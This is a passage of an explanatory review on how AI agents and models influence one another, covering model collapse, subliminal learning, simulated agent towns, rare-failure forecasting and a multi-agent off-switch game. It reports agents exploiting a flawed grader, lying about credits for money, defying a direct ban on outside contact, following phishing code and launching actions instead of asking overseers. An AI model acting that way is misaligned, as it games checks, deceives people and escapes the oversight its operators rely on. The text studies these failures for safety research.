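The comparison with people matters because a model might write better descriptions. Better writing could plausibly explain the result for abstracts, which Laurito and colleagues call inconclusive. For products, people mostly preferred the human descriptions, while most of the models strongly preferred GPT-4's. However, the people were research assistants rather than shoppers, and they made only 214 choices between GPT-4's product descriptions and human ones. Some models also tended to pick whichever option came first. Each pair appeared in both orders, so this habit would make the measured preference for machine-written text too small.

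Similar evidence comes from hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models that screen résumés favour text resembling their own. According to a summary, Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones*, the bias towards a model's own résumés was 67% to 82% across major models. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who did not.

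If applicants learn this, they have a good reason to let a model write their résumés. An employer that tested its screening model on older, human-written résumés would then have tested it on résumés unlike the ones it now receives. Perdomo and colleagues simulated the same kind of response with loan applicants, who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, without becoming any less likely to default. Both studies of the preference were experiments, and neither measured whether applicants respond this way in a real job market.

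### How much of the web is machine-written?

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so text that earlier models generated can affect later ones. In 2022, Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The measured shares are much lower and depend on what researchers count.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran an AI detector on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). The company Graphite also sampled Common Crawl but counted only articles and lists of at least 100 words, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). A third study, whose abstract appears in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated*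 (2026), looked at newly published websites.

| Reported by | What the researchers counted | Period | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages in the archive sample | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 sample | Over one third |
| FlowingData | New websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
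| Axios | New articles, mainly AI-generated | Since early 2025 | About half |

The 10% figure is lower mainly because many pages still online predate ChatGPT. The figure of over one third is less certain than it looks, because Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

Detectors also make mistakes. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the Pew detector flagged about 1% of pages on .com addresses, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 10%. On .edu and .gov addresses, it flagged about 0.5% of pages in early 2021 and about 1% in the first half of 2026, so it is hard to tell whether AI writing has increased there.

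Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed at around half since early 2025. But in Pew's data, the share of .com pages flagged as machine-written rose from 6.6% in the second half of 2025 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026. Both can be true because the archive would keep filling with machine-written pages even if their share of new articles stopped growing.

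Online text is also changing in style. The study FlowingData reports found evidence that more AI text online leads to less variety in meaning and a more positive tone. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes, which models picked up from journalism and academic writing, are about twice as common as in 2023. Training data taken from today's web would therefore contain them more often than the data used for earlier models.

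### When models train on earlier models' text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that training indiscriminately on machine-written text causes lasting defects in models, and that rare material disappears first. They call this *model collapse*.

Suppose one document in a thousand contains a certain rare phrase, and each new model trains only on a thousand documents written by the previous one. Even if the first model reproduces the phrase at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of its thousand documents will contain it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In that case, neither the next model nor any later one can learn the phrase. Common phrases are much less likely to disappear this way.

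Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments throw away the old data each generation, whereas data on the web accumulate. They trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new collection of the same size. Errors on held-out stories grew with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

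In another version of the experiment, a purely synthetic collection that grew as fast as the accumulated one replaced the old data. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data does not explain the difference.

The paper's theory explains why, using simple linear models. Take the first model's squared error as 1.

| Generation | Replace old data | Replace old data with a growing synthetic set | Keep all data |
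|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

When each generation's data replace the previous generation's, each generation adds its own random error to the error it inherits. If all the data are kept, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i, so its random error moves the model only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum of these contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

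Later papers dispute whether this counts as avoiding collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse unless fresh real data are added. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation produces a worse final model than training on real data alone. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

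Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below a fixed limit, which it does in their linear models. But that limit is 64% above the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. The error would have fallen if every later batch had also been real, so the synthetic data did harm even without causing collapse. In an experiment with images of faces, models gradually stopped generating details such as glasses, even with accumulation.

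On the real web, model output adds to human text more than it replaces it, since old pages remain available and people still write a large share of new ones. Developers can also choose which pages to train on. Runaway collapse is therefore unlikely, and the evidence for it comes from experiments, not from a deployed model. A slow loss of rare knowledge is more plausible and would be harder to notice, because benchmarks that report average accuracy give little weight to rare cases.

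### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that don't mention the trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the experiment. The procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
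2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

A student model sometimes names its teacher's favorite animal far more often after training than before. A developer who searched the training data for harmful content would find only numbers.

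Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues had trained their open models with *LoRA*, a cheap method that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Training adjusts the small matrices A and B, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. The effect was weak when r was very low or very high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

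The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a model's context. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, 19.9% with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, and 12.9% with an empty prompt.

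This makes the effect unlikely to spread traits through the web, because new models trained on web data learn from mixed text and have all their weights updated. It is more relevant when a company uses LoRA to train a model on another model's outputs. Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's training service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so the new results may not explain those cases.

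### Text about misbehaving AI

In 2025, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had learned from published transcripts of an earlier model misbehaving. Anthropic noticed this before release, but it is a documented case of one model's outputs affecting the development of a later commercial model through training data.

To test how much such text matters beyond a single case, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For two more, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well, depending on the model.

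The researchers then asked each model questions that described a situation and two possible actions, one of them *misaligned*, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
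| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Evidence is mixed on whether stories of bad AI make models worse. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter flagged about 9% of all the pretraining data, including fiction about evil machines, and repeated documents filled the gap. Adding bad examples, a more direct test, raised misaligned choices by only 6 percentage points in situations the documents covered and not at all in others. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

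The results changed again after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This may be because a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. However, the harm persisted when the researchers added bad examples only late in the initial training.

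The models were far smaller than current commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting over many steps with tools. Within those limits, the results suggest that developers gain more from adding good examples than from removing bad ones. The reports on the Hugging Face attack are now public too, so unless developers filter them, later models may train on detailed accounts of how a group of agents carried it out.

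## What can simulated societies of agents show about real deployment?

In a simulated society, a researcher can restore the starting conditions, change one thing, such as the agents or a rule, and run the simulation again to see how the outcome differs. Nobody can do this with Moltbook's first month, or with the weeks in which OpenAI's agents filled the German wikis with notes.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design, a simulated town of the same name built by the New York company Emergence AI. Each agent is a language model with a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and three kinds of memory: an automatic record of events, a diary the agent writes, and a list of its relationships with other agents. The town has more than 40 places and over 120 tools that agents use to act in it. Some tools work only in one place, so an agent has to go to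 the town hall to vote. Agents die if they run out of energy. The town's clock follows New York time, and a database records every action, message, vote and memory.

The first well-known simulation of this kind was Smallville, which Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google built in 2023 with 25 agents. DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026) credits it with first showing that language models could imitate social life and daily planning. The agents stored memories, scored them by importance and regularly drew broader conclusions from them. In 2024, the start-up Altera put more than a thousand agents into the game Minecraft for Project Sid. In a four-hour run, the agents developed separate occupations, a merchants' market and the beginnings of a religion.

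Smallville's agents were supposed to behave like people, so the way to test their realism is to compare them with people. That comparison matters less in studying how AI agents will behave in use, because the agents themselves are then the subject. The tools, the incentives and the other agents they meet are what need to be realistic.

### Simulations built around one question

In GovSim, language models share a fishing lake or another limited resource. The simulation tests the narrow question of whether the resource is still there at the end, which can be answered without interpretation.

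Overfishing resembles the polling agents' overload, except that the damage carries over to the next day. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains each evening doubles overnight, up to 100 tonnes. Ten agents can each take 5 tonnes a day indefinitely. If each takes 6, the stock falls to 80 tonnes by the second morning and 40 by the third, which is not enough for each agent to take 6 again.

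A simulation like this is short, so a researcher can run it hundreds of times, with and without a rule on catches, and compare how often the fish stock survives. GovSim's 54% success rate applies only to its own simulated resources, but a change in that rate after adding a rule would be evidence about the rule's effect.

Other simulations give the agents real work. The newsletter *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems and shared what they learned in a common library. They had correctly solved 37 after about an hour, when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. DeepMind classed 9% of the agents as exploiters and another 5% as converts, which hesitated before using the exploit.

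The library and the grader are close to what a real research group of agents would have, so this result applies more directly to real deployment than events in a simulated fishing village do. It also shows why complete logs are useful, because the final score was 71 out of 71 and only the timing of the answers reveals when the agents stopped doing the mathematics.

### Five towns with the same rules

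In the first season of Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings.

The table combines figures from the paper with the crime totals for Gemini, from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and for Grok, from Fortune (2026).

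| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 | 15 |

Agents had to do certain things to gain energy, so a town's extinction may be better evidence that the model neglected its energy supply than that it was violent. Grok's town died out within four days, with 183 crimes, or about 46 a day. Gemini's town had the same daily rate for 15 days without losing anyone, while GPT-5-mini's agents committed hardly any crimes and all died.

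The number of crimes was also a poor guide to honesty. Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent one, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. That count excludes 11 other cases in which agents had declared the deception to be an experiment.

The ledger matters because the researchers first used a language model to find deceptions, and it flagged too many. In the mixed town it flagged 28, of which the records confirmed 12. Some of the false alarms were agents truthfully reporting a theft. Nobody could have made this check on Moltbook, because there was no full record of what the agents knew or had done.

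Akkil and colleagues draw their main safety conclusion from the mixed town. They argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it, which would mean that testing each model separately can't certify a mixed group. The evidence varies by model:

| Model | Share of actions that were crimes, own town | Share of actions that were crimes, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
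| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's fall is large, but its own town lasted only four days, so the comparison may mix the effects of neighbours and time. Comparing Grok's first four days in both towns would be fairer. Claude's rise is much weaker evidence, since it consists of three crimes by one agent. The paper also describes the neighbours inconsistently, attributing Grok's restraint to a "low-violation majority" but elsewhere placing the Claude agents among a "high-violation majority". Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, so most residents were fairly law-abiding.

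The third Gemini agent committed three crimes. So three copies of one model behaved very differently in the same town under the same rules, and a town's crime rate can depend heavily on one or two residents.

### Eight towns and three staged attacks

The second season, Emergence World 2, began on June 29, 2026, and Emergence AI released the results in September. The fullest press accounts are Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) and Inc. Russia's. Eight towns of ten agents each began from the same starting state. In seven towns, all the agents ran on one model, a different one for each town: Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth used a mix of models. Most towns ran for 16 days, and the mixed one ran for 21.

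Agents bought energy with credits, which they could either steal or earn through work that the community approved by vote. An agent whose energy stayed at zero for 24 hours was permanently removed. All ten Grok agents were removed this way on the fourth day, so only seven towns faced the researchers' planned attacks.

The first attack was a phishing campaign that ran from the fourth day to the seventh. Messages led agents to a page that promised free credits and supplied code to run. Later messages included the code directly. In all seven towns, agents recognised the attack and warned the others, but some still followed the instructions. In Gemini's town, one agent used the code to raise its own balance. Three days later, the same agent burned down the bank because it expected a fault in the system to create new money, roughly as the attacker's page had suggested. The town's funds went to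 the attacker's accounts.

None of the towns cleaned up what the attack left behind. Three Mistral agents saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as useful technical documentation. A Gemini agent found the attacker's link in an old message 46 hours after the campaign ended and tried to open it again.

On the tenth day, every agent received a memo forged to look like it came from the town's administration. It claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town. No town's agents checked the claim before acting on it. Gemini's agents passed a constitutional amendment 78 minutes after the memo arrived, and then five more. They also voted to dissolve the central bank and planned to move to a parallel world that did not exist.

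DeepSeek's agents publicly refuted the memo after 2 hours and 45 minutes, while Claude's agents took two days. In the five days after their refutation, DeepSeek's agents still cited the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times. The agent that had published the refutation made 56 of these references, about a tenth of the total, which is the share expected from one resident in ten if writing the refutation had made no difference to it.

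The third attack, on the thirteenth day, was a search tool that let agents read one another's private diaries. The researchers told the agents that the tool came from a break-in. Nine Gemini agents ran 185 searches, 140 of which came from one agent. In GPT-5.5's town, agents ran 11 searches, all to find out what the tool had exposed, and none of them read another agent's notes.

In the strangest episode, which was not part of any planned attack, Claude's agents decided that their economy needed contact with people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, opened public channels and got replies from four real people. They kept going through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their instructions. When the researchers cut off the contact, the agents took a collective "vow of silence" and sent about 81% fewer messages to one another, although they had been instructed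 to keep working.

### What one run per model can show

Emergence AI ran each town in the second season only once, and Inc. Russia reports that the company warned that the results therefore don't show how often such things happen. A single run can show that an outcome is possible, but not whether it is typical or rare, because even an outcome that occurs in only 5% of runs could turn up in that one run.

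For a question such as "does the town survive?", a simulation run counts as one observation, even if it records a hundred thousand actions. The actions in one town share a history, so an early fire or a popular rumour affects everything that follows.

Some results have support beyond a single run. Emergence AI ran each set-up in the first season several times and got the same general outcome each time, although it published detailed figures from only one run of each. Grok's town died out within four days in both seasons, with different versions of the model. The second time, its agents ran out of energy before the planned attacks could have had much effect. It is fair to conclude that Grok models of this period do badly under these rules. The mixed town also calmed agents in both seasons. According to Inc. Russia, some agents that had committed dozens or hundreds of harmful acts a day in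 their own towns almost stopped in the mixed one.

The memo result has similar support, because seven different populations failed to check the memo. If each town independently had the same chance of checking first, and that chance was above about 35%, all seven would fail to check less than 5% of the time. So the failure was probably common in this set-up, but not necessarily universal. All seven towns read the same memo, so their agreement is little evidence of how towns would respond to different wording. Wording mattered a great deal for the sellers that Fish and colleagues studied.

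It is also unclear how much of the failure came from the group. The researchers showed the memo to every agent at once, and a single agent might have accepted it just as readily. A control run with one agent would settle this. The weak effect of DeepSeek's refutation is better evidence of a population effect, because it reflects what agents did with information already circulating among them. The same is true of the Gemini agent that recognised the phishing attack within minutes and later copied the attacker's style to get money from its neighbours.

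Surprising stories are the least reliable kind of evidence from simulations like these. Suppose agents might do any of 50 strange things, each with a 2% chance of happening in a given town. Eight towns would produce about eight strange stories, and the chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 3,000. A report of those eight stories would be accurate, but each event would be absent from 98% of towns.

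Press coverage favours such stories. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents developed a language that observers found hard to understand. Qubit's examples are closer to office jargon. For instance, GPT-5.5's agents said "clean null" when they had looked for something and confirmed that it wasn't there. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, writes that agents can "easily" team up to get around restrictions, but eight single runs can't support a claim about how often this happens.

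Measuring how much a condition matters takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new rule cuts failures from 40% to 20%, a researcher needs about 80 runs with the rule and 80 without. Emergence World 2 used nearly 50 billion tokens for eight towns, so 160 towns of the same kind would use about a trillion. Short simulations like the fishing lake are far easier to run that many times, but they leave out slow effects, such as an agent finding a malicious link again two days later.

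Akkil and colleagues argue that long runs are necessary because drift and new norms take time to develop. Emergence AI's researchers told Live Science (*AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*) that the agents turned to crime because they had time to develop distinct traits. Their data partly contradict this, because in the first season the towns diverged and the Grok agents died within a week. Many one-week runs would probably have been more informative than a few long ones.

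### How far a town resembles a workplace

More runs would not help if the town is too unlike the places where companies use agents. In Emergence World, agents can choose arson from a list of tools, and using it destroys nothing of value. Agents in most workplaces have no such tool, and their mistakes have real consequences. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that their counts of "crime" and "governance" are imperfect stand-ins for real crime and governance.

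The agents may also know they are in a simulation. Those in Claude's town almost certainly knew, because they set out to reach people outside it. This could bias the results in either direction. An agent might burn down a bank because it regards the town as a game, or behave unusually well because it suspects someone is testing it. Researchers could measure part of this effect by telling agents in some towns that the events are real, telling agents in others that they are not, and comparing what they do.

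These objections weaken some results more than others. The parallel world that Gemini's agents invented has no obvious counterpart in an office, but the phishing attack does, because agents at work also read messages from strangers, run code and save notes for later. The live agents in *Agents of Chaos* obeyed people who were not their owners and passed unsafe practices to one another, which makes the phishing results easier to believe. The agents in the towns also reached real people, so that result was not simulated. The towns had internet access, and the agents got four replies while their operators were trying to stop them.

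Emergence AI concludes that the system around an agent should prevent dangerous actions, whatever the agent thinks of them. For example, software could refuse to run outside code or pay unknown accounts. Qubit points out that the company sells services based on this idea, although its data are public for others to check. The phishing results support the conclusion, because agents that had recognised the attack still took part in it. But they do not show how well such barriers work, because the experiment did not compare towns with and without them.

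That comparison is the sort of question a simulation can answer well. How often a failure will happen in real use is a different matter, because the rate depends on two things:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of deployments in situation s) × (failure rate in situation s)

The sum covers every situation s that deployed agents might face. A simulation can estimate the second factor for the situations its designers included. It provides no information about the first, because the designers decided what would happen in the town. Suppose 90% of simulated groups act on a forged memo. If one real group in a thousand receives such a memo in a year, about 0.09% of groups will fail this way. If one in ten does, the figure is 9%. The simulation's results would be the same in both cases, and only data from real use can show which rate is closer to the truth.

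## Can the behaviour of a large population be predicted from small tests?

A simulated town cannot show how often a failure will happen in real use. If an instance produces the failure on its own, a developer can estimate the rate from a few thousand test queries, even if none of them triggers it. If instances influence one another, that estimate can be badly wrong.

### Forecasting failures that did not appear in the test

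A model that nearly always refuses a request for dangerous chemical instructions may still comply once in ten thousand attempts. If a developer tries 1,000 such requests and the model refuses them all, the measured failure rate is zero, and multiplying it by a billion deployment queries predicts no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same test by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that the query produces a given behaviour.

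Their method has five steps.

1. Collect test queries of the same kind as those expected in deployment.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of one specific harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
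5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the far end approaches one of only three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the line is straight. In practice, −log p for the riskiest query then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

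| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest, had an average error of 2.4 orders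 of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how different system prompts would affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In that test, their forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average.

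The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas real ones can be millions of times larger. The researchers also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, though they note that real attackers adapt.

The method also assumes that queries do not affect one another. The forecast probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour is

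1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The assumption that agents act independently is wrong if one agent's output changes what another is likely to do, though the error affects some forecasts more than others. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering an exploit. The chance that at least one finds it is 63%, and this stays true if agents share only finished exploits, because there is nothing to share before the first discovery. But the expected number of agents that use the exploit is one if they work in isolation, and could be thousands if the finder posts it on a message board. If agents also share partial discoveries, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face, the 63% is too low as well.

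### The same agent on both sides of a threshold

A small change in how many others each agent contacts can change how many agents pick up an exploit. Suppose each agent that adopts an exploit passes it to k others, chosen at random from a large population, and each of them adopts it with probability 0.3. As with the chatbot personas, the outcome depends on R, the average number of new cases each case causes, which here is 0.3k.

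With k = 3, R is 0.9. One case leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases in total, and the spread dies out. With k = 4, R is 1.2, and the idea can reach a substantial share of the population. If z is the share that eventually adopts it, then

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

because each agent receives an average of Rz persuasive messages, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−Rz). For R = 1.2, z is about 31%.

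| Agents contacted (k) | New cases per case (R) | Chance that one case starts a large outbreak | Share reached in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | None | None |
| 4 | 1.2 | 40% | 31% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 68% | 58% |
| 6 | 1.8 | 81% | 73% |

A test of one instance would measure 0.3 in every row, even though a population of 10,000 could have ten cases or more than 7,000.

A few trials with a group could also mislead. Suppose each agent that adopts an idea passes it to four others (k = 4), and each of those adopts it with probability 0.3. An idea that starts with one agent then dies out 60% of the time, so three trials would all end harmlessly about 21% of the time. It is more efficient to measure the adoption probability with single instances and find k from records of who contacts whom.

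The example assumes that every exposure is equally persuasive. Real agents give in more easily when several others agree, so the spread could speed up as more of them adopt the idea. However, Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is easy to mitigate for now.

### How groups settle on a name

A group can also develop a preference without anyone introducing it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a *naming game*. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list of single letters. If they pick the same one, both gain points, and otherwise both lose points. Each agent sees only its last five games. Its instructions do not mention a wider group, and it gets no reward for helping the whole population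 agree.

Most of the experiments used 24 agents and ten names, with one of four models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several names were about equally popular at first, then one quickly took over. Every group eventually agreed on one name, by round 15 for all the models except Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds.

If the agents had no preference, each name should have won equally often over many runs, but some won much more than others. One possible cause is that each agent already preferred certain names. When the list was the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose "A" in their first game, and the groups always settled on it. But with the list of ten names, which did not include "A", Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference in their first game, yet their groups still favoured certain names.

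Using a version with only two names, Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents respond to their history. An agent that succeeded in its first game kept the same name 99.4% of the time, and one that failed switched 97.3% of the time. By the third game, agents no longer treated the two names equally. For example, an agent that had chosen M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, returned to M 84.8% of the time. With the names swapped, it returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Differences like this led the whole group to favour one name.

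A significance test can miss a slight preference, so the agents may not have been perfectly neutral at the start. Their uneven response to mirror-image histories is stronger evidence, because it could produce the group's bias even if their first choices were neutral.

This also means a test of one instance could have found the bias if the tester had written invented histories into its context. With two names, there are 1,024 possible histories of five games, so a tester could try them all. With ten names, there are 10 billion, so the tester would need to know which ones occur in practice, and running the group is the easiest way to find out.

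The researchers then tried to overturn an established name. They took groups that had agreed on one of two names and introduced a committed minority of agents that always used the other. Everyone switched to the minority's name if the minority was above a critical size, but both names stayed in use if it was smaller.

The critical size depended on the name and the model. Overturning the name that groups tended to favour took a larger minority than overturning the other one, and the gap in strength between the two names varied widely between models, so no single percentage applies to language models in general. In theoretical models, the critical size is 10% to 40% of a population, and in an experiment with people it was 25%. If the critical size were 25%, five committed agents in a group of 24 would fail to change the name and six would succeed, so a tester who stopped at five would conclude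 that the convention was stable.

The experiment is good evidence that groups can acquire biases this way. But its numbers are little help in predicting how current agents would respond to a harmful convention, because the names were harmless, the game rewarded agreement, and all four models are now old.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe as a group because of how each one expects the others to act. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) showed that an agent has a reason to allow this when it is unsure what people want, because their decisions give it information.

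Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend this to several agents. Each can act without permission, ask a person first, or switch itself off. The person knows the true value u of the action but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves it with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. Suppose the agent believes that u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Asking is then at least as good as the alternatives if

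|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent therefore asks when it is unsure enough about the action, compared with how error-prone it thinks the person is.

In the paper's example, one manager oversees two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. If the other agent has scrapped its campaign, each agent values asking the manager at 0.49 and launching at 0.48. Each therefore prefers to ask, so both are corrigible when tested alone.

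The table gives the expected payoff to agent 1, then to agent 2, when neither campaign has been scrapped.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both ask, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Once both launch, neither gains by going back to asking. If an agent asks, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, so each agent launches its own to prevent that.

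The failure doesn't depend on the solo test's narrow margin of 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the other agent is going to act anyway, an agent should apply the same condition to its marginal contribution, which is the difference its own action makes to the total. Suppose each agent expects its own campaign to make a profit of m and the other's to make a loss of m. Agent 1's contribution then has mean 0.8m and variance 0.32, so it launches if m is above 0.2. Agent 2's has mean 1.2m and variance 0.72, so it launches if m is above 0.3. Alone, both agents ask as long as m is at most 0.5. The solo test therefore gives false reassurance whenever m is above 0.3 and at most 0.5.

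The problem disappears if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agents that are corrigible alone are then also corrigible as a group of any size. But adding even a small constant to the sum can remove this guarantee. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the failure across many other ways of combining the values, and conclude that it is the norm.

An earlier version of the paper has a different example, in which two countries' AI systems detect a cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait to consult people and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. A system should wait only if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is more than one in three. Testing either system alone would not show which outcome to expect.

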